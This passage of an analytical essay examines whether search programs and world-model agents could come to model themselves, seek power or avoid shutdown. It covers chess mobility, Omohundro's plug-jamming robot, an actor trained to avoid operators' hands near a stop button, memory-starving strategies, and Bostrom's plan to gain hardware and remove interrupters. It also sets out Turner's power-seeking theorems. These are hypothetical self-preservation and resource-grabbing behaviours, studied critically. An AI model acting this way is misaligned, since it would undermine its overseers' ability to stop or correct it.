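$$R_t = r_t + 0.997\,c_t\,R_{t+1}$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward and $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. An action that earns 5 points and ends the episode is worth 5. An action that earns nothing now but leaves 20 points to come is worth 19.9, so the actor learns to avoid the ending. Omohundro's robot jams its plug because of the same kind of calculation. DreamerV3's calculation covers only endings that occur in its data, such as losing a game.

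Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained Dreamer 4's world model on a fixed set of recorded Minecraft play. The agent then practised inside the model and obtained diamonds in the real game, a task of over 20,000 actions, without having played the game during training. The researchers report that such a model can learn mostly from video without recorded actions, and needs only a small amount of video that includes the player's mouse and keyboard actions. One reason to train this way is that letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error can be unsafe. The researchers kept information about the agent's current task out of the model's predictions, so that only actions could change the imagined future.

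### Robots and computer screens

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners that predict the results of a robot arm's movements and choose the sequence whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. Each planner combined an existing vision network, trained on broad collections of images or video, with a predictor trained on simulated robot-arm tasks.

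When the planner predicted five steps ahead, its rankings were reliable only for goals five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, success fell from 92 to 41 per cent as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. An arm may have to move away from the goal first, such as to get into position before grasping something, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead scores such detours badly. Chess engines have a similar horizon problem. With distant goals, replanning after each step succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, predicting all the way to the goal in 47 per cent, and aiming at nearby subgoals taken from an expert's demonstration in 76 per cent.

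In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a model that helps an agent plan its actions in Word, Excel or PowerPoint by predicting the next screen after a click or keystroke. They trained it on screens from other AI agents' use of these programs. The agent proposes several actions, compares the predicted screens and picks an action. To protect a workbook with a password, for example, it can compare the menus that different clicks would open. Task scores rose modestly, from 0.390 to 0.419 with a small language model as the agent and from 0.456 to 0.472 with GPT-4o.

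Better predictions may not add much more. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave agents a tutorial for each of 360 desktop tasks. They produced perfect predictions by saving a virtual machine's state, trying each action and then restoring that state. Their strongest agent completed 71.0 per cent of tasks without predictions and 72.3 per cent when it could see three steps into the true future, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents often could not tell from the future screens whether they had completed the task or were making progress.

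### Could the program appear in its own model?

When a program learns its own model of the game, there is no longer a proof that its search stays inside a closed formal domain. Learning a model of the game doesn't by itself give the program a model of itself, because what the model represents depends on the training data and on what it was trained to predict.

| System | What its model learned from | Own hardware | Operators or users | Own training |
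|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero in games | Its own play | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MuZero for video | Statistics from 20,000 clips | Absent | Only a target size | In the reward, not the input |
| DreamerV3 | Its own experience in over 150 tasks | A simulated body, in robot tasks | Absent | Absent |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded Minecraft play | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Alrasheed and colleagues' robot planners | Broad visual data, then simulated robot arms | The arm | People, as objects in the visual data | Absent |
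| Guan and colleagues' screen model | Recorded Office screens | Whatever Office displays | Whatever Office displays | Absent |

A model that includes the robot's arm is a self-model in a thin sense. *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026) describes another robot planner whose camera sees both the robot and the objects it handles, so the learned dynamics cover both. But the search runs on a separate computer, so the model's predictions would reflect a broken arm but not a power cut in the server room. When the camera is mounted on the moving body, as in some of the data behind *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the machine may appear in its own model only as a changing point of view.

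A learned model could come to include the machine's operators without anyone intending it. Suppose people sometimes press a warehouse robot's stop button, the camera records a hand reaching for it, and the log marks the episode as over. A model like DreamerV3's could learn that a hand near the button means no further reward, and an actor trained in this model could learn to keep away from hands. The robot would not need a programmed drive for self-preservation or any idea of what a computer is. Engineers could prevent this particular behaviour by leaving interrupted episodes out of the data, as the board-game version of MuZero happens to do.

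Broader training data make such checks harder. According to *One from Infinity* (2026), developers now train general world models on video from across the internet, which no one can inspect frame by frame for people, computers and switches. Some computer agents use a language model as the world model. The prompt in *R-WoM* (2025) instructs the language model to predict the effects of an action, including changes to files, network requests and messages from the operating system. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about servers, power cuts and the training of AI systems, so it can describe almost anything in the forum's example of the man in the next room. It may still have no information connecting those facts to the program doing the planning. If that program runs on the computer it controls, though, a predicted screen could show the program in the list of running processes,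 and one of the available clicks would close it.

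## Does safety come from the searcher being absent from its own search?

A chess engine searches only over positions, a SAT solver over truth values, and a route planner over roads. None of them searches over the computer running it, whereas a computer agent can see its own entry in a list of running programs. Some people think chess engines, SAT solvers and route planners are safe because they don't appear in their own searches.

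Let $s_0$ be the state of the problem at the start, *p* a plan, *T* the transition model applied to each action of the plan in turn, and *v* the evaluation function. The search gives the plan the score

$$V(p) = v\big(T(s_0, p)\big)$$

This formula doesn't depend on whether the computer is on, how much memory it has or whether someone is about to unplug it. Two plans that end in the same chess position get the same score, even if one would keep the computer running for another year. So the search cannot favour a plan for keeping the computer running.

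If a search's formula leaves out the computer running it, then almost by definition the search cannot favour a plan for its effect on that computer. But the computer's state still affects which plans the search has time to examine, and the formula describes only one search. Training, evolution or a programmer running tests may choose between whole programs by how well they do on real machines, and that process can favour a program for what it does to its computer.

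### Outside the game and inside the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the contrast behind this claim in *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated essays from 2018. One character, Alexei, plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and changes only through a controller. He is bigger than the game, so he can hold all of it in his head, and nothing in it can hurt him or alter how he thinks.

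Their other character, Emmy, is playing real life. She is made of the same matter as everything around her. She is too small to hold a complete model of the world she is part of, and that world can change or destroy her. Demski and Garrabrant call her an embedded agent, and argue that the usual mathematics of rational choice suits Alexei much better than Emmy.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. Stockfish's search is outside chess as Alexei is outside his game. The computer running the search is part of the world, as Emmy is, but the search computes nothing about that computer or its surroundings.

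An agent that treats itself as outside the world can still guard its power supply. Omohundro's formula puts the chess robot in roughly Alexei's position, because the robot sends out actions and receives sensations but leaves its own calculation out of its predictions. The robot still jams its plug in place, because its model predicts no more wins once the plug is pulled. It can do this without representing the plug as its own. The searcher's absence therefore protects people only if the search leaves out everything that tracks the searcher's condition, whether or not the program labels it "me".

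Leaving all of that out can be dangerous. If a robot's model omits its own processor, its calculations don't count the damage from dropping an anvil on that processor. They would also ignore harm to a person the model omitted, as happened when the robotic arm in Moscow injured a boy's finger.

### Programs that manage their own thinking

Real engines are not completely blind to themselves. They read a clock, decide how long to think, and choose which parts of the tree to search further. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a general theory in *Principles of Metareasoning*, published in 1991. They treat each computation as an action that has a benefit and a cost. Simplified, the value of doing a computation *k* before moving is

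$$\text{value}(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_m u_m \text{ after } k\right] - \max_m u_m \text{ now} - \text{cost of the time}$$

where $u_m$ is the program's estimate of how good move *m* is.

Suppose a program estimates that move A is worth 0.40 and move B is worth 0.30. Examining B further has a 20 per cent chance of raising its estimate to 0.80, and otherwise lowers it to 0.175. The program would play B in the first case and A in the second, so the expected value after looking is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.48. That is 0.08 more than playing A immediately, so the computation is worthwhile if the time it takes reduces the expected value by less than 0.08. Examining A further would move its estimate to either 0.45 or 0.35, which gains nothing because the program would play A in both cases.

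Stockfish uses a cruder method. It sets a target time for the move based on the time left on its clock, then adjusts the target after each round of the search. It searches for longer if its score has dropped or its best move keeps changing, and for less time if the best move stays the same. If the target were 10 seconds and the falling score and changing best move multiplied it by 1.3 and 1.2, the engine would search for 15.6 seconds. It also sets a maximum time for the move.

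An engine doesn't seek more time because its only choices are whether to keep searching and where to search. It can read the time remaining but has no option to change it. Suppose a programmer added a third choice, asking the organisers for ten more minutes, with an estimated benefit of 0.15 and an estimated penalty of 0.01 for asking. Russell and Wefald's rule would then select the request whenever it had the highest value, without the program needing a new drive.

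Stockfish already does a little of this, since a quick move in an easy position saves time for a harder one later. Players can even gain time by moving, because many games add a few seconds to a player's clock with each move. People sometimes shuffle a piece back and forth to build up their clock. With three seconds added per move, White can gain six seconds by playing two instant moves, and if Black shuffles too, the position ends up the same.

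Stockfish's search doesn't look for this, because the clock is not part of a position. If a programmer added both players' clocks to the state and made the evaluation function account for the value of time, the same search over the same legal moves would find the trick. So what matters about partial self-reference is whether the search represents the searcher's resources as something its own actions can change.

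### Every search is also a physical process

One reader of *Two senses of "optimizer"*, who saw every running program as a physical machine behind guardrails, argued that a SAT solver's variables, clauses and algorithm are mathematical objects that never run. The running program is an arrangement of matter in a computer that corresponds to these objects, and it may do things that the mathematics doesn't show.

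Skalse accepted that every optimizer_1 can also be seen as an optimizer_2, but thought this view misleading in many cases. The reader replied that the guardrails are always slightly imperfect, which is why people like Bostrom worry about all optimizers.

The better answer seems to be that side effects such as waste heat don't steer anything. The participant who gave this answer also thought the source of the feedback was decisive. If a program's score comes from inside the computer, the program optimizes only states inside the computer.

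One objection is that all feedback comes from the real world, since every computation runs on a physical machine. This is true, and it matters in some cases. A score that depends only on a chess position is the same on any working machine, but a score that depends on who won a timed match also depends on processors, memory and whatever else was running. Search can exploit a score based on match results without representing any of those factors.

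### Starving other programs of memory

In the discussion of Shah's post on coherence arguments, one participant remarked that nobody had seen a chess program stop other programs on a computer in order to play better. Another said that a chess tree search would never hit on this, although an evolved chess program might. A third called that unimaginative and described how a program like AlphaZero could learn to do it:

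1. The search stores its tree in memory, and the tree grows as the search continues. The programmer has forgotten to set a limit, or has set the wrong kind, such as a limit on depth instead of on the number of positions.
2. In some games the search uses up the memory. The operating system then stops a program to free some, and it may pick one that didn't cause the shortage. The commenter had seen this happen on Linux.
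3. The search expands into the freed memory, examines more positions and wins more often for the rest of the game.
4. Training reinforces whatever came before the wins. The network learns to spread its search widely early in the game, until the memory runs out, and then to use the extra room.

The program would have no action that referred to another program, and no representation of one. The commenter was unsure that ordinary AlphaZero could learn this, because the benefit might look like noise in its estimates, but thought a variant whose network directly controls how the tree grows was more likely to learn it.

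*Memory issues*, a documentation page for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), explains that the engine keeps its whole search tree in memory, at 250 to 350 bytes per position. A computer with 16 gigabytes has room for about 50 million positions. If a long search exhausts the memory, either Lc0 or other programs will crash. Users can set a memory limit, leaving some slack because Lc0's own count is inexact. When it reaches the limit, Lc0 stops searching but still appears to be thinking. Stockfish avoids the problem because its transposition table has a fixed size.

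The learning steps are much less plausible. AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations per move, which would use about 0.3 megabytes of memory at Lc0's rates. Filling 16 gigabytes would take roughly 60,000 times as many simulations. Searches long enough to exhaust a computer's memory mostly happen when people analyse a position with a finished network, which is no longer learning.

Self-play is another obstacle. Both sides use the same network, and usually the same machine, so freed memory would help the opponent too. The result of a game only records which side won, so training would barely reinforce an advantage that both sides share.

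Filling the memory would also help the engine only if the operating system stopped some other program. When memory runs out, Linux normally stops the program using the most, which would usually be the engine. Suppose the engine normally wins half its games, wins 55 per cent with the extra memory, and forfeits if it is stopped. Filling the memory then raises its win rate only if the operating system stops some other program more than 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91 per cent, of the time.

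The participant who had raised the subject argued that the story depends on details of how the program and the operating system handle memory. The programmer could not have learned of the problem from a theorem about utility maximizers, but capping the program's memory would prevent it. A cap is a good answer to this leak, but somebody has to think of it first.

### A crashed opponent and a borrowed signal

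The commenter modelled the scenario on a real case. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play noughts and crosses against one another, on a board without edges and with five in a row to win. Most submitted ordinary search programs. One entry was a neural network that its makers had evolved by varying a population of networks and keeping the ones that won.

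This network's move encoding let it name very distant squares. Evolution favoured networks that played such a move straight away, because it won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues retell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of such cases from researchers who evolve programs.

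A board without edges is formally well defined, and a move to a distant square is legal on it. The leak arose because finite computers had to store that board. Nothing in the network represented memory or crashes. The effect was also much easier to learn than the one in the AlphaZero story, since a crash immediately counted as a win and only the opponent crashed.

In the other well-known case, reported in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself. They built each candidate out of real transistors and measured its output. Some of the successful circuits, instead of producing their own signal, used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers.

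The circuits had no model of the laboratory or of anything else. If Bird and Layzell had tested them in a simulator without radio waves, the trick would have scored nothing. The circuits that used it depended on equipment that happened to be in the room and would have been useless as oscillators anywhere else.

### Searching a model and searching the world

In a 2021 post called *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth distinguished searching by trying candidates in the world from searching by evaluating them in a model of it. Someone looking for the key to a lock can try every key on the ring, or measure the lock and compare the measurements with a list of key shapes. If the latch is broken, the first key they try will open the door even if it doesn't fit the lock, so they may pick the wrong key. Comparing measurements can't produce that error because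 the list contains no information about latches.

Searching a model usually takes fewer resources than running trials on a real lock, and people can do it before the lock exists. But its answers are only as accurate as the model. Trials test the lock itself, along with all the incidental features of the setting.

In a reply to Skalse, Demski thought the distinction between the two kinds of optimizer was much the same as his own between selection and control. He added that people often develop a method for controlling something in the world and test it in a simulation. They have direct access to the simulated environment, so they make improvements that only make sense there.

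Chess programs involve both kinds of search at once:

| Process | Candidates | How it tests them | Can it favour an effect that no model represents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish choosing a move | Lines of play | By the written rules | No |
| A SAT solver | Assignments | By the formula | No |
| Training AlphaZero | Network weights | By games between running programs | Yes, if the effect changes results |
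| Volunteers improving Stockfish | Changes to the code | By games on contributors' computers | Yes, but people read the code |
| The evolved noughts-and-crosses player | Networks | By matches between running programs | Yes, and it did |
| Bird and Layzell's circuits | Arrangements of transistors | By measurement in a laboratory | Yes, and it did |

Stockfish's developers keep the changes that win more games. A change that only makes the code run faster can pass, so the process selects partly for how well the engine uses its hardware, which the engine's search never represents. A change that slowed down the opposing copy on the same computer would also win games. A developer who read the code would presumably reject it, but the match results alone would count in its favour.

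Leaving a searcher out of its own model protects against plans to help the searcher, but not against unsafe strategies found by trial and error. With trial and error, safety depends on what counts as success and whether anyone checks how the winning candidate achieved it. A reader of Skalse's post made a similar point about learned parts that nobody can inspect. If training rewards such a part for performance, it may settle on any strategy that works, without a good model of why.

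### Leaving the self out on purpose

Chess engines have no model of themselves because the game they model doesn't include them. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes deliberately designing much more capable systems to lack a self-model too. Such a system would build a model of the world from something like all the data on the internet, but the model would contain no concept of "me". The paper describes this proposal as preliminary brainstorming, and argues that the system would be safe to operate and could still invent new technology.

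A reply to Skalse gives a reason to doubt that leaving a searcher out of its own search makes it safe. A system asked for a cure for cancer is more useful if it accounts for the cost, the pain and the public's reaction. But the more of the world it models, the closer it gets to representing that nobody will be cured if people switch it off five minutes before it finishes. Its designers would need to leave such facts out of its model, and even then it might plan to build a second AI to help with the work.

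The oracle's proposer agreed that people should expect self-knowledge by default. A good model-builder finds patterns in any information it has, including information about its own reasoning. If it notices that an image of a tree has appeared in its imagination, it can learn how its imagination works, see that it resembles the AI systems described in newspapers, and conclude that it may be one. The proposer wanted a strict rule to keep introspective information out of the world model, but didn't know how to build one and worried slightly that the rule would also impair the system's reasoning. Skalse thought that leaving the self out might, if anything, be easier than putting it in.

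Both could be right about different systems. Leaving the searcher out takes no effort when a programmer writes the model by hand for one game. It takes continual effort when the model is learned from broad data that mentions computers, operators and off switches, as some models in computer agents already are.

### A plan to get more computing power

In the passage of *Superintelligence* that Skalse criticized, Nick Bostrom worried about software that searches for ways to search. Before looking for a solution, it plans which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. It scores these plans by an internal criterion, such as a high chance of finding a solution in the time allowed. A plan to get more computing power and remove anyone who might interrupt could therefore score highest.

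Suppose the software's computer does 10 trillion steps an hour, and the software has three hours to solve a problem. It considers three methods.

| Method | Steps on the problem | Steps spent getting hardware | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the default order | 100 trillion | None | 10 hours |
| Search in a better order | 60 trillion | None | 6 hours |
| Spend an hour obtaining a machine ten times as fast, then search in the better order | 60 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.6 hours |

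Only the third method meets the deadline. If the software counted steps instead, as theorists do when they compare algorithms, the second method would win, with 60 trillion steps against 70 trillion. One reader of Skalse's post proposed this fix. A fixed formula that estimates speed would remove the incentive to change the hardware, because faster hardware doesn't reduce the count.

If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that somebody stops the program, the six-hour method finishes with probability 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74 per cent, and the 1.6-hour method with about 92 per cent. A search that includes this risk will rank quicker methods higher. It will select a plan to act on the person who might stop the program only if its options include some way of affecting that person.

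Engineers already use programs that search for ways to search. Some look for the best settings for a SAT solver by timing it on sample formulas, so their criterion is measured time, as in Bostrom's example. They stay harmless because the candidates are settings, such as how often the solver restarts, and no combination of settings can make the solver order a new computer.

The reader who proposed counting steps had first imagined a program that, simply by running, makes the computer emit radio waves that reach a wireless router, then uses the internet connection to rob a bank account and have more hardware delivered. Software that picks the program it predicts will finish soonest might pick this one. Skalse replied that this depends on the design, since a very intelligent system may contain a search algorithm that is not very intelligent itself and has no access to the system's model of the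 world. The reader answered that the inner program could use its hardware as makeshift sensors and work out its own model.

Bird and Layzell's circuits are some evidence that hardware can pick up more than its designers intended. But evolution found the radio signal by trials, and probably because a slightly stronger signal scored slightly better. The route from radio waves to a delivered computer pays off only at its last step, so trial and error would be very unlikely to find it. A search could find it only by predicting it, and would then need to represent:

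- its own computation, as something that takes time on a particular machine
- the speed of that machine, as something that events outside it can change
- its outputs or side effects, as actions that lead other computers and people to do things
- for the second half of Bostrom's plan, the people who might stop it and what would prevent them

Bostrom's passage infers these from the sophistication of the search methods, and Skalse objected to that inference. Better search methods don't supply any of them. A SAT solver could become a million times faster and still represent nothing about its own computer, unless somebody wrote a formula describing it. A broad learned model of the world could supply most of them at once, even if the search using it were quite weak.

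## Do game engines already seek power on the board?

A chess engine tries to increase the number of moves available to it, called its mobility, though it cannot plan to get more computing power. Programmers have rewarded mobility since the earliest designs for chess programs. Mobility has no value under the rules, which reward only checkmate, but engines pursue it because it helps with nearly everything else a player might need to do. This makes it look a lot like an instrumental goal.

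### Counting moves in 1950

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, suggested this evaluation function for a program that nobody had yet written:

$$\text{score} = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \ldots$$

Each Δ stands for White's number minus Black's. The first six letters count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, while *D*, *S* and *I* count three kinds of weak pawn. *M* is the number of legal moves, weighted at 0.1, so ten extra moves are worth as much as a pawn. Because Black's moves are subtracted, taking a move away from Black is worth as much to White as gaining one. Shannon called the 0.1 a rough estimate.

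The same year, Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, tested the idea on master games. In 78 games that ended in a win by move 40, the winners had more legal moves than the losers, and their lead grew as the game went on. Slater then took 380 games in which neither side had won material by move 20. The results lay close to a straight line:

$$f = 0.086 + 1.658M$$

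Here *f* is White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games, and *M* is now White's lead in mobility on a scale from −1 to +1. If *M* is the difference in moves divided by the total, a lead of 40 moves to 32 gives *M* = 0.11 and *f* = 0.27. Slater found the same value of *f* when White was a pawn ahead at move 20. In Shannon's formula, those eight extra moves are worth 0.8 of a pawn, so his rough estimate was close to Slater's result.

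Mobility was much less useful for predicting single games. Slater reports 89 penalty points per 100 games for random guesses, 63 for ranking the games by mobility and 55 for combining mobility with material. Slater still thought that a program could play tolerable strategy by maximising its lead in mobility, as long as it also dealt with immediate threats. Checkmate leaves the loser with no legal moves, so Slater saw it as the natural end of this process. But if a player has no legal moves and is not in check, the game is a draw by stalemate.

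*Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* (MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing) records an objection from Alan Turing, who was in the audience. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful sign of who stood better, but doubted that a player should aim for it. He compared this to studying the laundry of successful men and deciding to get ahead by sending more shirts to the wash. Slater replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of an advantage, so it could hardly be just a result of that advantage.

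The first move of a game gives Turing some support. If White moves the king's pawn two squares, White will have an average of 30 legal moves on the next turn, taken over Black's 20 replies. Moving it one square gives 29.95, although strong players much prefer the two-square move. Developing the king's knight, which is among the best first moves, gives only 22.

### A free move for the opponent

Having the turn is also an advantage, and chess players say that someone who wastes a move loses a tempo. Null-move pruning uses this advantage to save search time. Suppose it is Black's turn, and White will avoid the position if Black can reach a certain score, called beta. The engine lets Black pass and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If Black still reaches beta, the engine assumes that a real move would do at least as well and stops searching the original position.

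With 30 moves per position and perfect move ordering, an engine must score 30<sup>4</sup>, or 810,000, positions to prove that one good move holds up in an 8-ply search. If it passes instead and searches 4 plies, it scores 900.

The method assumes that being able to choose a move is never worse than doing nothing. Shannon proved that if chess players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw from the opening position. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either.

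In real chess, passing is illegal, and having to move can lose the game. Players call this zugzwang, from the German for being forced to move. One example has White's king on d6 and pawn on c7, Black's king on c8, and Black to move.

- If it is White's turn, the game is a draw. Moving the king to c6 stalemates Black. Any other king move abandons the pawn, which Black then takes, leaving only the two kings.
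- If it is Black's turn, Black loses. The only legal move is king to b7. White plays king to d7, and the pawn becomes a queen on the next move.

Suppose an engine using null-move pruning reaches this position with Black to move, and a draw is enough for Black to reach beta. The engine lets Black pass, finds that White can do no better than draw, and stops searching, so it scores a lost position as a draw.

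Many programs therefore don't try a null move when the side to move has only its king and pawns, because zugzwang is most common in such endings. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2002) adds a further search when a zugzwang seems possible. This method detected most zugzwangs and still produced smaller search trees on average than the standard method. But according to *Null Move Pruning*, a programming guide, most engines skip this check because zugzwang is rare and the extra speed matters more than the occasional mistake.

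### Does mobility help in every game?

Mobility seems to help a chess program even when its evaluation function contains no chess knowledge. In an experiment by Beal and Smith, a program gave random scores to the positions at the end of its search, yet it played better the deeper it searched. *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, by Levene and Fenner, starts from this experiment and studies the part that mobility plays in the result.

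Suppose every position at the end of the search gets a random score between 0 and 1, where higher is better for White. One White move leaves Black two replies and another leaves Black five. Black picks the reply with the lowest score, and the lowest of *n* random scores averages 1/(*n* + 1). The first move is therefore worth 1/3 on average and the second 1/6, and the program will prefer the first five times out of seven. When it is White's turn, the highest of *n* random scores averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so positions where White has more moves look better. The search therefore favours positions that give its own side more moves and the opponent fewer, although nobody programmed that preference.

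This calculation isn't specific to chess, so mobility should also be useful in general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before a match and has to play without human help. A program can count legal moves under any rules, and early programs used mobility in the evaluation functions they built for themselves. Later ones relied more on playing many random games to the end and seeing who won.

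Mobility does not help in every game, though. In Connect Four, both players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so neither ever has more moves than the other. In antichess, a chess variant in which captures are compulsory, a player wins by losing every piece or having no legal move, so a program that kept maximising its own options near the end would be avoiding a win.

The number of options can also mislead in Nim, where players take turns removing matches from a single pile on each turn, and whoever takes the last match wins. With two piles of five, the player to move has ten legal moves but loses against correct play, because the opponent can copy every move in the other pile. With only one match left, the player to move has one option and wins. Options are useful when at least one of them is likely to be good, but random scores make ten options look better than one even when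 all ten lose.

### AlphaZero learns about mobility

AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, with no formula like Shannon's. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined whether its network came to represent mobility anyway.

They defined mobility as the mobility score in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. For each layer of the network, they trained a probe, a simple linear formula that estimates this score from the network's internal activity, on 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for many human concepts and at many stages of the million-step training. Many concepts were hard to recover until about 32,000 steps, then quickly became much easier.

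McGrath and colleagues also used six of Stockfish's scores to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Material and space had some weight in the prediction by 2,000 training steps. Mobility, king safety and threats had no detectable weight until after 8,000 steps, and their weights rose substantially from 32,000 steps, about 3 per cent of the way through training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the network adopted standard openings, including the two-square advances of the king's and queen's pawns, which leave White with many possible moves.

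So an instrumental goal that Shannon wrote by hand in 1950 seems to have emerged from training on wins and losses. The evidence is correlational, however. A probe shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it, and AlphaZero may represent something else that varies with mobility. Mobility also doesn't explain most of the improvement at that stage. The network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who studied the games, attributed the difference to a better grasp of material.

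Probes can find only the concepts people test for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts without starting from a list made by people. It found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, and tested whether four of the world's top grandmasters could learn from them.

### Two ways to measure options

Researchers have tried to define "keeping options open" for any agent in any environment. One definition is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's next *n* actions can carry about the state it ends up in:

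$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(a_1,\ldots,a_n;\,s_n)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state $s_n$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the actions have no effect, empowerment is zero. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A knight alone on a chessboard can reach two squares from a corner and eight from the centre, so its empowerment one move ahead is 1 bit in the corner and 3 bits in the centre.

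Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, objected that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of *n*. In one of their examples, it keeps changing according to whether *n* is odd or even. They instead define power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

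A reward function *R* represents a goal by giving a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1. $V^*_R$ is the total discounted reward the agent gets from state *s* if it acts as well as possible, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the goals it might have. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

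Suppose a robot stands in a doorway. It can switch itself off for good, or enter a room with two spots, where it can stay on either spot or move between them. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

Once the robot is off, it gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power there is 1/2. In the room, suppose the two spots are worth 0.3 and 0.8. The robot does best by going to the second spot and staying, and the formula gives 0.8 whatever the value of γ. The larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the robot's power in the room is 2/3.

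The random chess program's preference for mobility comes from the same arithmetic. The table adds more spots, and the robot can reach each one in one step from the doorway or any other spot. In the last column, the robot gives the distant future almost as much weight as the present.

| Spots in the room | Power when off | Power in the room | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
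| 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1/2 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

### What the theorem says and assumes

Turner and colleagues' theorem does not need the rewards to be random. There are six ways to assign any three different numbers, such as 3, 2 and 1, to "off" and the two spots. "Off" gets the highest number in two of them, and in the other four, the robot should enter the room. In the theorem, "most" reward functions means most of these rearrangements.

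The main theorem compares sets of states an agent could end up in. If one set contains a copy of another, heading for the larger set is at least as good under most rearrangements of the rewards among states. Shutdown is usually a single state the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is at least as good under most rearrangements. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

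The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally, which no learned program does in a complicated environment.
- Rewards belong to states.
- The larger set really does contain a copy of the smaller one.
- For the main theorem, the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
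- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

Chess has finitely many positions, and both players can see the board, but the other assumptions fit engines badly. Engines don't play perfectly, and the rewards in chess are far from random. There are a huge number of ways to be checkmated, but they all count as a loss, so their number gives an engine no reason to head for them.

Turner and colleagues also show that the best action does not always lead to the state with the most power. In one small example, the first of two routes leads to a state with power 3/4 and the second to a state with power 2/3. Yet the second route is best for two thirds of randomly chosen reward functions, because the first is usually a detour. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They also write that an agent disempowering people would be harmful, but that nobody yet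 understands formally when power-seeking leads to this.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the assumption of optimal behaviour, so its argument also covers imperfect agents. It requires only that a decision-maker be "retargetable", meaning that people could direct it towards different outcomes by changing its settings. If gaining power makes many more outcomes possible, most settings direct the system towards outcomes that require power. But this is a claim about most possible settings, and developers do not choose settings at random.

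### Objections to the theorem

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires sampled at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them gains her resources. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration, her probabilities of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. If she faces a series of choices, she also leans towards acts that give her more choices later.

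Gallow therefore agrees with part of the theorem but denies that this bias amounts to seeking power in the ordinary sense. More options can bring drawbacks, such as longer deliberation or other people's resentment. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, she may not want to stop to take over the world, even if that would let her calculate more of them. Turner and colleagues' robot can't have this reluctance unless somebody includes it in the description of the states. If Sia is very disruptive, protecting her own life may also leave more to chance than ending it.

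A reader of Gallow's argument objected that most random desires would make control over the future valuable, so Sia would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that if she commits to a complete plan, then for any two plans, she is equally likely to prefer either one. More plans begin by gaining power, which biases her somewhat towards starting that way, but a second bias competes with it. The disagreement is partly over whether to count plans or compare them in pairs.

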